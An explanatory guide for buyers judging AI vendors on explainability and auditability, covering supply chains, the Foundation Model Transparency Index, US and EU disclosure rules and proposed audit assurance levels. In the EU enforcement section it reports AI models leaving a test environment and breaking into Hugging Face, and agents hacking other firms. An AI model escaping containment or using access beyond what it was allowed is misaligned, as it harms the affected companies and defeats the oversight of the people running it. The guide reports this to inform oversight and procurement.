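# How buyers can judge AI model vendors on explainability and auditability

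## What a buyer needs to know about a model it cannot inspect

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and sell access to them, and other companies build products on top. A hospital or bank that uses a model usually has no copy of it. It sends text over the internet to someone else's machines and receives text back. Even a buyer who could inspect the model might not know what to look for. The World Economic Forum made this point about governments in *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020), noting that they rely on their suppliers' expertise and may lack the skills to trace why an algorithm makes a particular decision.

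The buyer therefore has to judge the vendor, meaning whoever sells it the model or product, on explainability and auditability. Explainability is the vendor's ability to say why a model produced a given output or behaves in a given way, with evidence that the explanation is true. Auditability is the degree to which someone other than the vendor can check claims about the model or the company that makes it. People often call both "transparency", but a vendor can have one without the other.

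### How a model reaches the buyer

An AI purchase usually involves four parties. The developer trains the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well. A cloud host runs the model on its own machines. An integrator sells a product built on the model, and the buyer uses that product. One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic, for example, trains the Claude models and sells Claude Code, a programming tool that runs on them. A vendor that only integrates a model may know little more about it than the buyer does.

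Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a general pattern in which each party can see and control only the parts it manages. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is an example. Its Bedrock service runs models from many developers. According to AWS's *Data protection*, after a developer delivers its model, AWS copies the software into accounts the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither the logs nor what customers send and receive. AWS itself stores traffic for some models, which are listed in the European cloud edition of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS by default stores all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what an automated filter flags, but it does not pass the stored text to the developer.

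Most buyers will want that protection, but it leaves the people best placed to diagnose a bad answer with no record of it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a version of this problem in 2025, when infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's responses for several weeks. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) highlighted the company's admission that its privacy practices had made users' reports harder to investigate.

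Integrators also add their own instructions. Nearly every product gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives before the user's text. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that every organisation in the chain can add such instructions but can see only its own. Legal scholars call this limit the "accountability horizon", a term that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) credits to Cobbe and colleagues. A company's view of the chain tends to stop at the firms it has contracts with.

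| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, training data, its own test results | Customers' text on a host such as AWS; the integrator's instructions |
| Cloud host | The running model, its logs and, for some models, stored traffic | How the developer trained the model |
| Integrator | Its own instructions, and the documents and filters it adds | Weights, training data, instructions that others added |
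| Buyer | The text it sends and the text it gets back | Nearly everything else, sometimes including which model answered |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a user at the end of an AI supply chain may never hear of a risk. A supplier may know of the risk and keep quiet, most likely for commercial confidentiality, it may not know that it has created the risk, or the risk may exist only once the parts work together. Neumann and Singh illustrate the third reason with an imaginary workplace chatbot. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. A database supplies their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply. The company ends up with a formal report on someone who had a stressful afternoon, even though an audit of the language model alone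 would find nothing wrong.

### How a language model differs from ordinary software

Most organisations already manage with software they cannot inspect. Language models are harder to buy this way, partly because nobody wrote the rules they follow. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from a US health policy research group, describes older claims software that uses decision trees. If such a program approves a scan, a programmer can find the branch that approved it. Newer systems learn patterns from past claims and use them to predict decisions. A language model's response to a sentence depends on billions of weights set during training, and no line of code corresponds to "refuse this" or "cite that clause".

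A model can also give different answers to the same request. Users of some models can set the "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely option. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, reports that one of Alibaba's Qwen models gave 80 different answers when sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave New York City.

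The answers varied because a server handles many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes the model's choice of word. When the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change also slowed processing. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Hosts accept variation at temperature zero in exchange for faster service, so a buyer with enough leverage could ask a host to remove it.

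Variation between a model's runs matters more for some uses than others. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) describes three runs of OpenAI's GPT-5, which gives users no temperature setting, on the same 43 software requirements. The success rate stayed close to 96%, but for ten of the requirements the number of valid test cases differed between runs. A buyer who needs output in bulk can accept that variation, but one who has to answer for a particular letter the model wrote may be unable to reproduce it.

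Then there is change over time. In March and April 2026 users of Claude Code complained that it had got worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three alterations:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers.
- On March 26 it released an efficiency measure with a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made it forgetful.
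- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that told the model to keep its text short.

The product kept its name throughout, and nothing changed for customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface. Online software commonly changes without notice, but the company's own tests were notably poor at predicting the effects of these changes. The instruction about length had gone through several weeks of internal testing without trouble. Only a broader set of tests, run after the complaints, showed a 3% drop on one of them.

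### Explaining without being checkable, and the reverse

That episode is also a fair example of explainability without much auditability. Anthropic explained why its product had misbehaved, dated each cause, and gave evidence from removing lines of the system prompt one at a time and measuring the difference. Few software companies publish as much, but an outsider cannot confirm most of it. In its account, Anthropic does not name the test that showed the 3% drop, and outsiders know about the internal experiments that hid the bug from its engineers only from the company's description. Users had spotted symptoms, and some posted examples that others could reproduce, but they had to take the company's word for the causes.

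By contrast, Alibaba has released the weights of the Qwen model used in the Feynman experiment. Anyone with the hardware can run it a thousand times, change its underlying arithmetic and publish the results, as Thinking Machines did without needing Alibaba's help. This makes the model highly auditable. The experiment explains why the model's answers differed from one another, but not why it produces "Queens" more often than "New York City", or what in its training caused this. Access to the weights does not answer either question.

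Another limit of open weights, as Neumann and Singh note, is that the software around the model can stay as opaque as before, so a customer who buys a finished product may gain little from public weights.

### The documents and tests a vendor can offer

Buyers who cannot inspect a model depend on what others report about it. Developers publish a model card or a system card with most major releases. A model card describes the model's intended uses, test results, risks and limits. A system card covers the same points for the model together with its safeguards, such as filters on what it may answer. The developer writes both, and an integrator's product may behave differently from the model they describe.

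Many of the numbers in such cards come from capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score models. Benchmarks make models easy to compare, but a high score on programming problems or medical exams is weak evidence that a model will quote the right clause of an insurance policy.

Buyers also need to know who ran the tests. In a first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own model, with full knowledge of it and an interest in the result. In a third-party evaluation, an outside body runs the tests. It has less to gain from a good score, but its access limits what it can find. With black-box access, it can only send the model inputs and read the outputs, while white-box access also lets it inspect the model's weights and internal computations. A third party with black-box access may see no more of the model than an ordinary customer does, so a buyer who is told that a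 model was "independently tested" still needs to know what access the tester had.

Buyers can still learn a good deal from black-box testing, such as whether they are getting the model they pay for. Resellers that pass requests on to a developer can save money by secretly sending some to a cheaper model, and users have no direct way to tell (*KBF*, 2026). *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that uses only the returned text and measures how surprising the answers would be if the advertised model had written them. On 26 honest services, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When a cheaper model answered one request in ten, the test caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 arrangements tried, and less often in the other three. A buyer could use such a test as grounds to question a reseller, but it would be weak evidence for a lawsuit.

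### An insurer and its four questions

A hypothetical US health insurer wants a model to draft letters to members who appeal against refused claims. A qualified staff member decides each appeal, and the letter gives the decision and the reasons for it. The insurer has shortlisted two vendors and plans to score them against each other.

The plan is ordinary. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC, 2025), the state regulators' joint body, surveyed 93 health insurers around the start of 2025, and 84% reported some use of AI or machine learning. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (2026) gives the survey's figure for using AI to decide claims as 44%, and adds that the tools sold to insurers often write correspondence as well. It also finds that many insurers keep no record of how accurate their models are, although nearly 92% of those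 in the survey had adopted principles for governing AI.

An appeal letter carries legal weight. Section 503 of ERISA, the federal law on employers' benefit plans, requires a plan that denies a claim to give "the specific reasons" in terms the member can understand and to offer a "full and fair review", as quoted by the US Labor Department's Employee Benefits Security Administration. According to KFF, as of May 2026 no guidance had settled what a full and fair review means when AI is involved. Some states go further. Illinois allows only a clinical peer to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect automated care-review systems at any time. At least 25 states have issued guidance based on a model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, under which regulators may ask about a vendor's systems as well as the insurer's own.

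An insurer may have to answer questions about a model it has never inspected, and its contracts can make this harder. Mondaq's *Blue Cross Advocates for Less Regulation of AI by States* reports that the Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, a trade body, asked regulators to make it optional for insurers even to name their AI vendors, because of confidentiality agreements with those vendors.

Before it signs anything, then, the insurer would put four questions to each vendor.

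1. **Why did the model say this?** If a letter tells a member that the policy excludes a treatment, the insurer needs to know whether the model took that from the policy, from the reviewer's notes or from nowhere. A plausible reason composed afterwards will not do.
2. **How does it fail?** The vendor has probably seen the model make certain errors repeatedly. The insurer wants to hear of these known failure modes, and of the conditions that bring them about, before its members find them.
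3. **Who has checked?** The answer should give the names of the testers, say who paid them, and state what access they had and which version they tested.
4. **What did they not check?** A test of the developer's model in English may have left out the integrator's product, letters in Spanish and everything that changed after the test.

Buyers already have longer lists, such as Open Contracting Partnership's *Key questions to ask*, which was written for public bodies. Its dozens of questions cover explainability, audits of outside AI providers and version control for prompts. Most are about what the buyer itself will do, and none is about what an audit left out, which is the easiest thing for a vendor to avoid mentioning.

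Even with full answers to all four questions, the insurer would have to decide which kind of evidence should count most, and its advisers could reasonably disagree. Some would buy from the vendor that publishes the most about its model, including its known failures. Others would give weight only to what an independent auditor has verified, preferably with an assurance level, which grades how much confidence the audit supports. A third group would say that no organisation should use a model to tell people why it refused them something unless the vendor can show what produced the model's explanation. And some would set aside most of the paperwork, run both models on a few hundred of the insurer's old appeals, and buy the one that makes fewer mistakes.

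## The case for judging vendors by what they disclose

The advisers who favour disclosure have the simplest plan. The insurer would send both vendors the same written questions and prefer the vendor that answers more of them and is more open about what goes wrong.

Sending vendors a list of questions takes little work, even for a company with no machine-learning staff, whereas an audit requires specialists and a trial on old appeals takes weeks of staff time. Because both vendors face the same questions, the insurer can compare their answers side by side. Written answers also commit a vendor to more than a salesperson's claim on a call that the model "hardly ever" invents a policy clause. If the vendor puts an error rate in a dated document, a regulator, a court or the next customer can hold it to that figure.

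In theory, a question that a vendor leaves blank is also informative. If answering takes little time or money and buyers assume the worst of a blank, any vendor with a decent answer has a reason to give it, so the remaining blanks should mostly belong to vendors with something to hide. Researchers have now scored AI companies' disclosures for long enough to test this theory.

### From model cards to system cards

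Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card in their 2019 paper *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted each card to break down a model's test results by relevant conditions, such as the age or sex of the people in a photograph. Most models at the time did one job, so a page or two could describe a model fairly well.

Language models have many uses and come with safeguards, so developers moved on to system cards. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023, and the card for a major release can now be more than a hundred pages long.

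Longer documents can still leave out basic facts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 developers and gave six of them (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Many of the six still publish a model card or technical report. Coverage of a topic can also shrink from one card to the next. OpenAI's GPT-4 card explained how the company enforced its usage rules, from automated detection to warnings, suspensions and bans. The 2025 card for its o3 model covered enforcement with little more than a remark that the model can decline to generate some images.

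Buyers therefore learn little from knowing only that a vendor has published a system card. They need a list of what the card should contain, and the Index is the most developed one available.

### How the Transparency Index works

The Index began in 2023 as a yearly scorecard by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities. It covers companies that make foundation models, which are large models, mostly language models, that other companies use to build products. The researchers rate how much a company discloses about its main model and its conduct, so a company could score well with a mediocre model.

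The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Every indicator has a definition, notes on what satisfies it and a sample answer.

- 34 concern what goes into a model, including training data, human labour, computing power, energy and money.
- 30 concern the model itself: its properties, abilities, risks and safeguards, and how the developer releases and updates it.
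- 36 concern its use, such as who uses it, what the developer forbids, and how the developer handles problems after release.

The scoring took most of a year and went as follows.

1. **Choosing companies.** The team contacted 23 developers in April 2025. Seven agreed to write reports on themselves. The team wrote the reports for six more that it considered too important to leave out, among them Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. It judged each company on one flagship model.
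2. **Gathering evidence.** The seven volunteers had four to six weeks to answer all 100 indicators, and they could include facts they had never published. For the other six, the team searched company websites, model cards, papers and regulatory filings. It also ran an AI agent over the same kinds of source. On average the agent found material that people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material that people had found on eight. People checked everything it returned.
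3. **Scoring.** Two team members independently scored each of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the rest by discussion.
4. **Hearing objections.** Every company received its draft scores with the reasons for them, including those that had not volunteered, and had a week to reply. Many went on to argue their case by email and in meetings. On average companies clarified or corrected their answers on 18.9 indicators, and the final scores were 9.71 points higher than the drafts. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

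A developer can earn a point without disclosing the information if it says that it lacks the information and names the party that has it. It can usually also earn one by showing that a contract forbids disclosure. Writer, a US company that sells models to businesses, earned every point for data on usage, although no company gave detailed figures on how much people use its model. Writer had said that it lacks some of this information because its customers hold it. A point therefore means that the company gave a straight answer, which may be "we don't know". That answer is valuable to a buyer, but a company that scores 95 may not have disclosed all the information those 95 points cover.

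### The 2025 scores

| Company | Score out of 100 | Main customers | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Businesses | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Businesses | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Businesses | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Both | Index team |
| Google | 41 | Both | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Businesses | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Both | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Both | Index team |
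| Meta | 31 | Consumers | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Both | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | Both | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | Consumers | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | Both | Index team |

(In one passage Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28. The scores in the table are the ones that fit their average.)

The average score in 2025 was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the team had rewritten the indicators. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were revised and only nine stayed the same. Many of the revisions were stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, even one as general as "text generation". The new rule requires a list of the abilities that the developer deliberately targeted in the later stages of training. The 2025 edition also added four companies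 that all scored 32 or less. Without them, the average would have been about 49.

Some of the decline is real, though. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years got lower scores the second time, and a few withdrew facts they had given before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. Amazon's change matters more to buyers. In 2024 it said it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan text models and give them time to migrate. In 2025 it said it does not publicly disclose how it handles versions of the newer Nova models, although its Bedrock service labels each model with a stage in its life cycle. An insurer would want to know about this change before choosing Nova, given the unannounced changes to Claude Code.

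The scores also partly reflect how much effort a company put into reporting. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Companies that write their own reports can include unpublished facts that no outside researcher would find. They may also be more open, since they averaged 4.6 points against 3.5 on six indicators that a company can satisfy only with something already public, such as a change log or downloadable weights. So effort probably has a large effect, but it does not explain the whole gap. It would be unwise to read much into the five-point difference between Anthropic and Google, because the Index team wrote one company's report and the other company wrote its own.

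The four business-focused vendors did far better than the rest, averaging 68 points against 30 for the seven companies that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses ask for assurances because they take on the risks of the models they build on. If they are right, the insurer is the kind of customer that gets answers. But four companies are a small group, and Amazon scored only 39, so selling to businesses does not guarantee openness. IBM's lead also calls for caution, because almost all its answers follow the format of the team's samples, which suggests that it prepared specifically for the assessment. The Stanford centres that house the Index also have partnerships with IBM and Google, although the researchers say that these did not affect the scores.

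The best-known American developers scored in the middle, between 31 and 46. These were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The researchers guess that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little reward for a high one. This is a problem for the theory about silence. The leading developers leave so many blanks that a buyer who assumed the worst about each one would have to rule out most of these developers, and with them many of the most capable models.

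Asking companies to disclose more often works. During the 2024 edition, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models' weights from theft. An earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their weights had found nothing public from 11 of them, and Wan and colleagues credit the improvement partly to the Index itself. But companies are becoming less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30% in a year. One company that refused said its team was too busy, and another said this type of transparency is not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the highest-scoring companies do sell to businesses. A single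 insurer also has less leverage than a ranking that newspapers cover.

The scores also describe models that have since been replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so a buyer in late 2026 will find the questions more useful than the ranking.

### The indicators that matter most to a buyer

Most of the 100 indicators serve researchers, regulators or the public. For example, the insurer doesn't need to know how much water cooled the chips during training to write its letters. Below are ten indicators that are relevant to its decision, with the number of companies that earned the point for each.

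| Indicator | What the insurer would learn | Companies, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities evaluation | How the model scored on tests of ability before release | 12 |
| Reproducible capabilities evaluation | The code and prompts needed to rerun those tests | 2 |
| Train-test overlap | Whether test questions were in the training data, which inflates scores | 0 |
| Risks evaluation | How the model did on tests for harmful behaviour before release | 4 |
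| External risk evaluation | Which outside parties the developer hired to test for risks | 5 |
| Mitigations efficacy | Whether the developer's safeguards work | 3 |
| Model dependencies | Which other models this one derives from | 7 |
| Versioning protocol | How the developer labels and retires versions | At most 7 |
| Change log | What the developer has altered | 13 |
| Permitted and prohibited uses | Whether the developer allows letters about refused health claims | 13 |

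The insurer should also ask for the default system prompt and any record of past misuse. It should ask whether its host serves the same version of the model that the developer tested, because some hosts save money through quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits and can change the model's answers. It also needs the policy on keeping and deleting data, because appeals contain medical details. Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of companies including Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI do not explain whether or how they remove a user's data from the training data after a deletion request.

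In the table, twelve companies published results on what their models do well, but only four published results on what might go wrong. The researchers point out that good test scores sell models, while published risks could invite lawsuits. Vendors disclose most where disclosure helps them, so a buyer that only counts answers will give too much credit for marketing. Buyers also need evidence from outside the documents to tell whether vendors report the failures they know of.

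The Index also leaves two of the insurer's four questions mostly unanswered. None of its 100 definitions covers why a model gave a particular answer. The closest one covers whether users can see the reasoning a model writes before it replies, but that text may not reflect what produced the reply. No definition mentions what outside testers left out. The Index also covers only developers. If the insurer's vendor is an integrator, it has no score, and the insurer has to ask it the questions directly.

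### What US agencies must ask for

The US government now requires its agencies to request documents from AI vendors. The White House's Office of Management and Budget set out the rules in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum's stated purpose is narrow. It implements an executive order against "woke AI", and agencies must satisfy themselves that the language models they buy are truthful and ideologically neutral. But the documents have wider uses, and a footnote allows agencies to use them more broadly when comparing bids, if they have said so in advance.

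Every request for bids on a language model must ask for four things:

- the acceptable use policy, which the developer normally writes
- a model card, system card or data card
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles, for which a general inbox will do

Almost any established vendor could supply the documents the first tier requires in an afternoon. Vought expects a card to outline all essential information about the product, but he sets no minimum for test results and no test of quality. The first tier therefore mainly excludes vendors with no documentation.

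An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the model, can move to an enhanced tier. This one is much more useful. It covers:

- steps in training that affect factual accuracy
- the system prompt, especially its instructions for cases where reliable information is missing or contradictory
- the kinds of output that filters block
- the results of the vendor's own bias tests, with the method
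- scores that compare the model's accuracy or honesty on ambiguous and straightforward questions
- product features that make the model cite its sources
- changes that a vendor has made to another company's model, such as extra filters, prompts or further training

The insurer could copy most of this list unchanged. Its letters must be based on the policy and the reviewer's notes, so it would care most about cited sources and what the model does when it lacks information. If the vendor is an integrator, the item on changes to another company's model is the most valuable, because the developer's card will not cover those changes.

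Vought also tells agencies that, where practicable, they should avoid forcing a vendor to hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights, and should ask only for enough to judge how the vendor manages risk. This is sensible advice for most buyers. An insurer, for example, could do nothing with a file of weights, and demanding it might drive away a good vendor. Vought also acknowledges that what an integrator or reseller can supply depends on how far the developer is willing to cooperate.

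Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### What EU law gives to integrators

In the United States, vendors must provide documents to sell to the government. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to produce them for some private customers. Developers of "general-purpose AI models", which are roughly the same as foundation models, must keep technical documentation and give part of it to "downstream providers", which in most purchases means the integrator. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* explains that developers must also publish a summary of their training data, using a mandatory template from the EU's AI Office. Some free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties,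 unless they count as posing "systemic risk" under the Act.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to comply, although following it is not conclusive proof that they have. It includes a standard form with a column of crosses for each kind of reader: the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers. An integrator should receive, without having to ask:

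- the model's name, versions and release dates, and any earlier model it derives from
- a general description of its architecture, for which the form suggests 20 words, and its size within a broad range
- the kinds of input and output it handles, with their maximum sizes
- the acceptable use policy, the intended uses, and the types of system that suit the model
- the technical requirements for connecting to it
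- the types of training data and their broad origins, such as web crawling or user data

Only the authorities can obtain the model's exact size, the energy used, and the account of how the developer trained the model and why it made its main choices. They must request this information and keep it confidential.

The integrator's part of the form would help an engineer connect the model, but it would do much less to help someone decide whether to trust it, since it has no space for test results or known errors. A separate commitment in the Code partly makes up for this by letting an integrator request further information that it needs for a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations". The developer should reply within 14 days except in unusual circumstances. Developers must also keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market. An integrator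 that never asks for more information is a poor source on its own product, so the insurer might reasonably ask what its vendor requested and what the developer sent.

A US insurer isn't entitled to any of this, but a developer that sells in Europe should already have written the documents, which makes it harder to argue that they would be too much work. Whether a developer has signed the Code is a weaker signal. Wan and colleagues report that seven of the 13 companies in the Index had signed it in full by late 2025. They included Mistral, which scored 18, but not AI21 Labs, which scored 66. The Code's form and the Index are also not entirely independent, because Rishi Bommasani, who helps lead the Index, was vice-chair of the group that wrote the Code's transparency chapter.

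The duties took effect in August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Hill (2025) reports in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that enforcement for models already on the market starts a year later than for new ones, which means August 2027. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on August 24, 2026.

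Integrators can also use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) to report a developer that has not supplied the required information. They must give their names, which may deter a small company that depends on the developer. A customer that only uses a finished product cannot use this channel, and the Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, which is open to everyone, does not cover these duties. A European insurer in the same position would have to rely on its integrator to complain.

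The most prominent enforcement so far has concerned conduct rather than paperwork. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after agents from both companies hacked other firms. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act covers such cases. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on December 6 and that formal investigations could open that month.

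Benifei's complaint supports both sides of the argument about disclosure. The public and a regulator learned something important from a voluntary blog post, but the regulator with the strongest powers in the field had to wait for the company to write it.

The EU's approach also has a drawback for everyone else. Developers give much of what they write under the Code to regulators and integrators in confidence, and buyers cannot compare vendors using documents that only a regulator has read. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes a wider shift towards private disclosure and finds that progress in public reporting is uneven across 13 developers.

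### When a document is complete and untrue

The main objection to this approach is that a vendor can fill in every box with false statements. The Index team checks whether an answer is specific enough to earn the point, but it cannot confirm most of what a company says about its training data or internal tests. IBM told the team that its Granite 3 model cost about $10 million to build, and outsiders have to take that figure on trust. A buyer that rewards full documents may therefore favor the vendors that are best at writing them. AI21 Labs gained 19 points by clarifying its answers, which did not make its model any better.

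Supporters of disclosure can accept nearly all of this, but they reply that a false statement in writing is easier to catch than an omission, and has worse consequences for the vendor when caught. Vought, for instance, tells agencies to make the document requirements a condition of payment, so that a vendor that refuses to correct a breach can lose the contract. Written disclosure also makes honest mistakes visible. Wan and colleagues reproduce part of IBM's answer on risk testing, which gives a score for each type of harm, including 0.81 for leaks of personal information, where higher is better. The scores are labeled Granite 3.0, but the Index assessed Granite 3.3. There may be a good explanation, and a buyer who noticed the mismatch could ask IBM for it because IBM had disclosed the test.

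The reply is convincing for some claims and weak for others, because it depends on someone being able to find out that a statement is false and on the vendor expecting this. If a vendor promises 60 days' notice before it retires a version, the insurer will soon know whether it keeps the promise. The insurer can check a claim about cited sources by opening a few of them. But a customer could use the model for years without discovering that the vendor was wrong about the training data, or about how often a safeguard failed in the developer's own tests. To check those claims, the insurer needs someone who has more access than it does and no stake in the sale.

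## The case for independent audit

Advisers who favour independent audit would give a vendor's claims little weight until a qualified outsider had confirmed them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for this in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that would gain from more auditing, such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, and UL Solutions, which certifies products. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that the lead author, Miles Brundage, had just founded AVERI, a nonprofit that advocates audits of the leading developers.

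It would help if developers published more, but publication alone probably cannot justify trust. Some of the facts a buyer would want should stay secret. If a developer explained exactly how its filters recognise requests for help with a weapon, it would help people evade them. Developers may also keep risky models for internal use, where no customer can test them. Other facts are harmless to publish but hard to interpret. A low score on a test of hacking ability might mean that the model cannot hack, or that the testers did not try very hard to make it hack, and it takes a specialist with the full record to tell. Financial auditing handles a similar problem by having an accountant read private records and publish a conclusion that investors can use.

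Independent audit appeals to the insurer because one audit can serve all of a developer's customers. A company with no machine-learning staff then benefits from experts it could not hire itself.

An audit in this sense combines verification, which establishes whether a specific claim is true, with evaluation, which measures the company's systems and practices against a standard. Both depend on information that the company has not published. Brundage and colleagues set out eight principles:

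- Audits should cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.
- Auditors should examine the whole company as well as its models.
- Every audit should state how much assurance it gives.
- Auditors should have deep access to confidential material, with strong protection against leaks.
- Findings should expire when the system or the company changes enough to undermine them.
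- Auditors should be expert and independent.
- Auditors should follow a standard process that others can repeat, but choose their own tests.
- Reports should give the scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning, with at least a summary for the public.

The insurer should look closely at the audit's scope, because even an excellent audit could omit the error that worries it most, a letter that cites an imaginary policy exclusion. Such a letter is a case of unintended behaviour, but the paper is mostly concerned with large-scale harm. When it compared its categories with 300 recent entries in the AI Incident Database, it left out a case of made-up citations in a book on machine learning because the harm was too slight.

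### Four levels of assurance

People use the word "audit" for anything from a few weeks of testing to years of close supervision. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish these kinds of audit. They describe their cost figures as loose estimates, and their dates for the top two levels assume that heavy investment starts soon.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Feasible from (as estimated in January 2026) |
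|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor examines one system, mostly through black-box access. The auditor can also test several versions of the model, read the reasoning it writes before it answers, see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and switch off safety filters. The company adds an overview of its safeguards, an organisation chart and written statements about training, which the auditor largely accepts without checking. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help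 with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor can catch dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork, but cannot tell whether staff do what the paperwork describes.

This modest level is the best currently available, because at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary customers. The paper includes METR's review of a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude models among the first AAL-1 audits. METR also read unredacted material, so it could say publicly whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable.

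At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It gets grey-box access (a partial view of the model's internals), samples of training and testing logs, and records of past incidents and release decisions, and it interviews staff in several departments. It reruns some of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers receive. It might then conclude that the company's results are reproducible and that the company followed its own rules before a release. It still has to assume that the samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it, and it could miss a secret training run.

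AAL-2 is the most useful step on the scale for a buyer. It can expose a vendor that publishes only its best results or whose staff ignore its safety policy, which scoring public documents cannot do reliably. It requires agreed methods and better protection for trade secrets, but no scientific breakthrough, so it is a realistic near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

An AAL-3 auditor has white-box access to all the company's models and may examine any system, process or decision, usually over several years. The auditor also tracks how the company uses its computing power, so it could conclude that no undisclosed training run above a certain size took place. It still has to assume that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. A very skilled deception, such as tampering with the monitoring, could still succeed.

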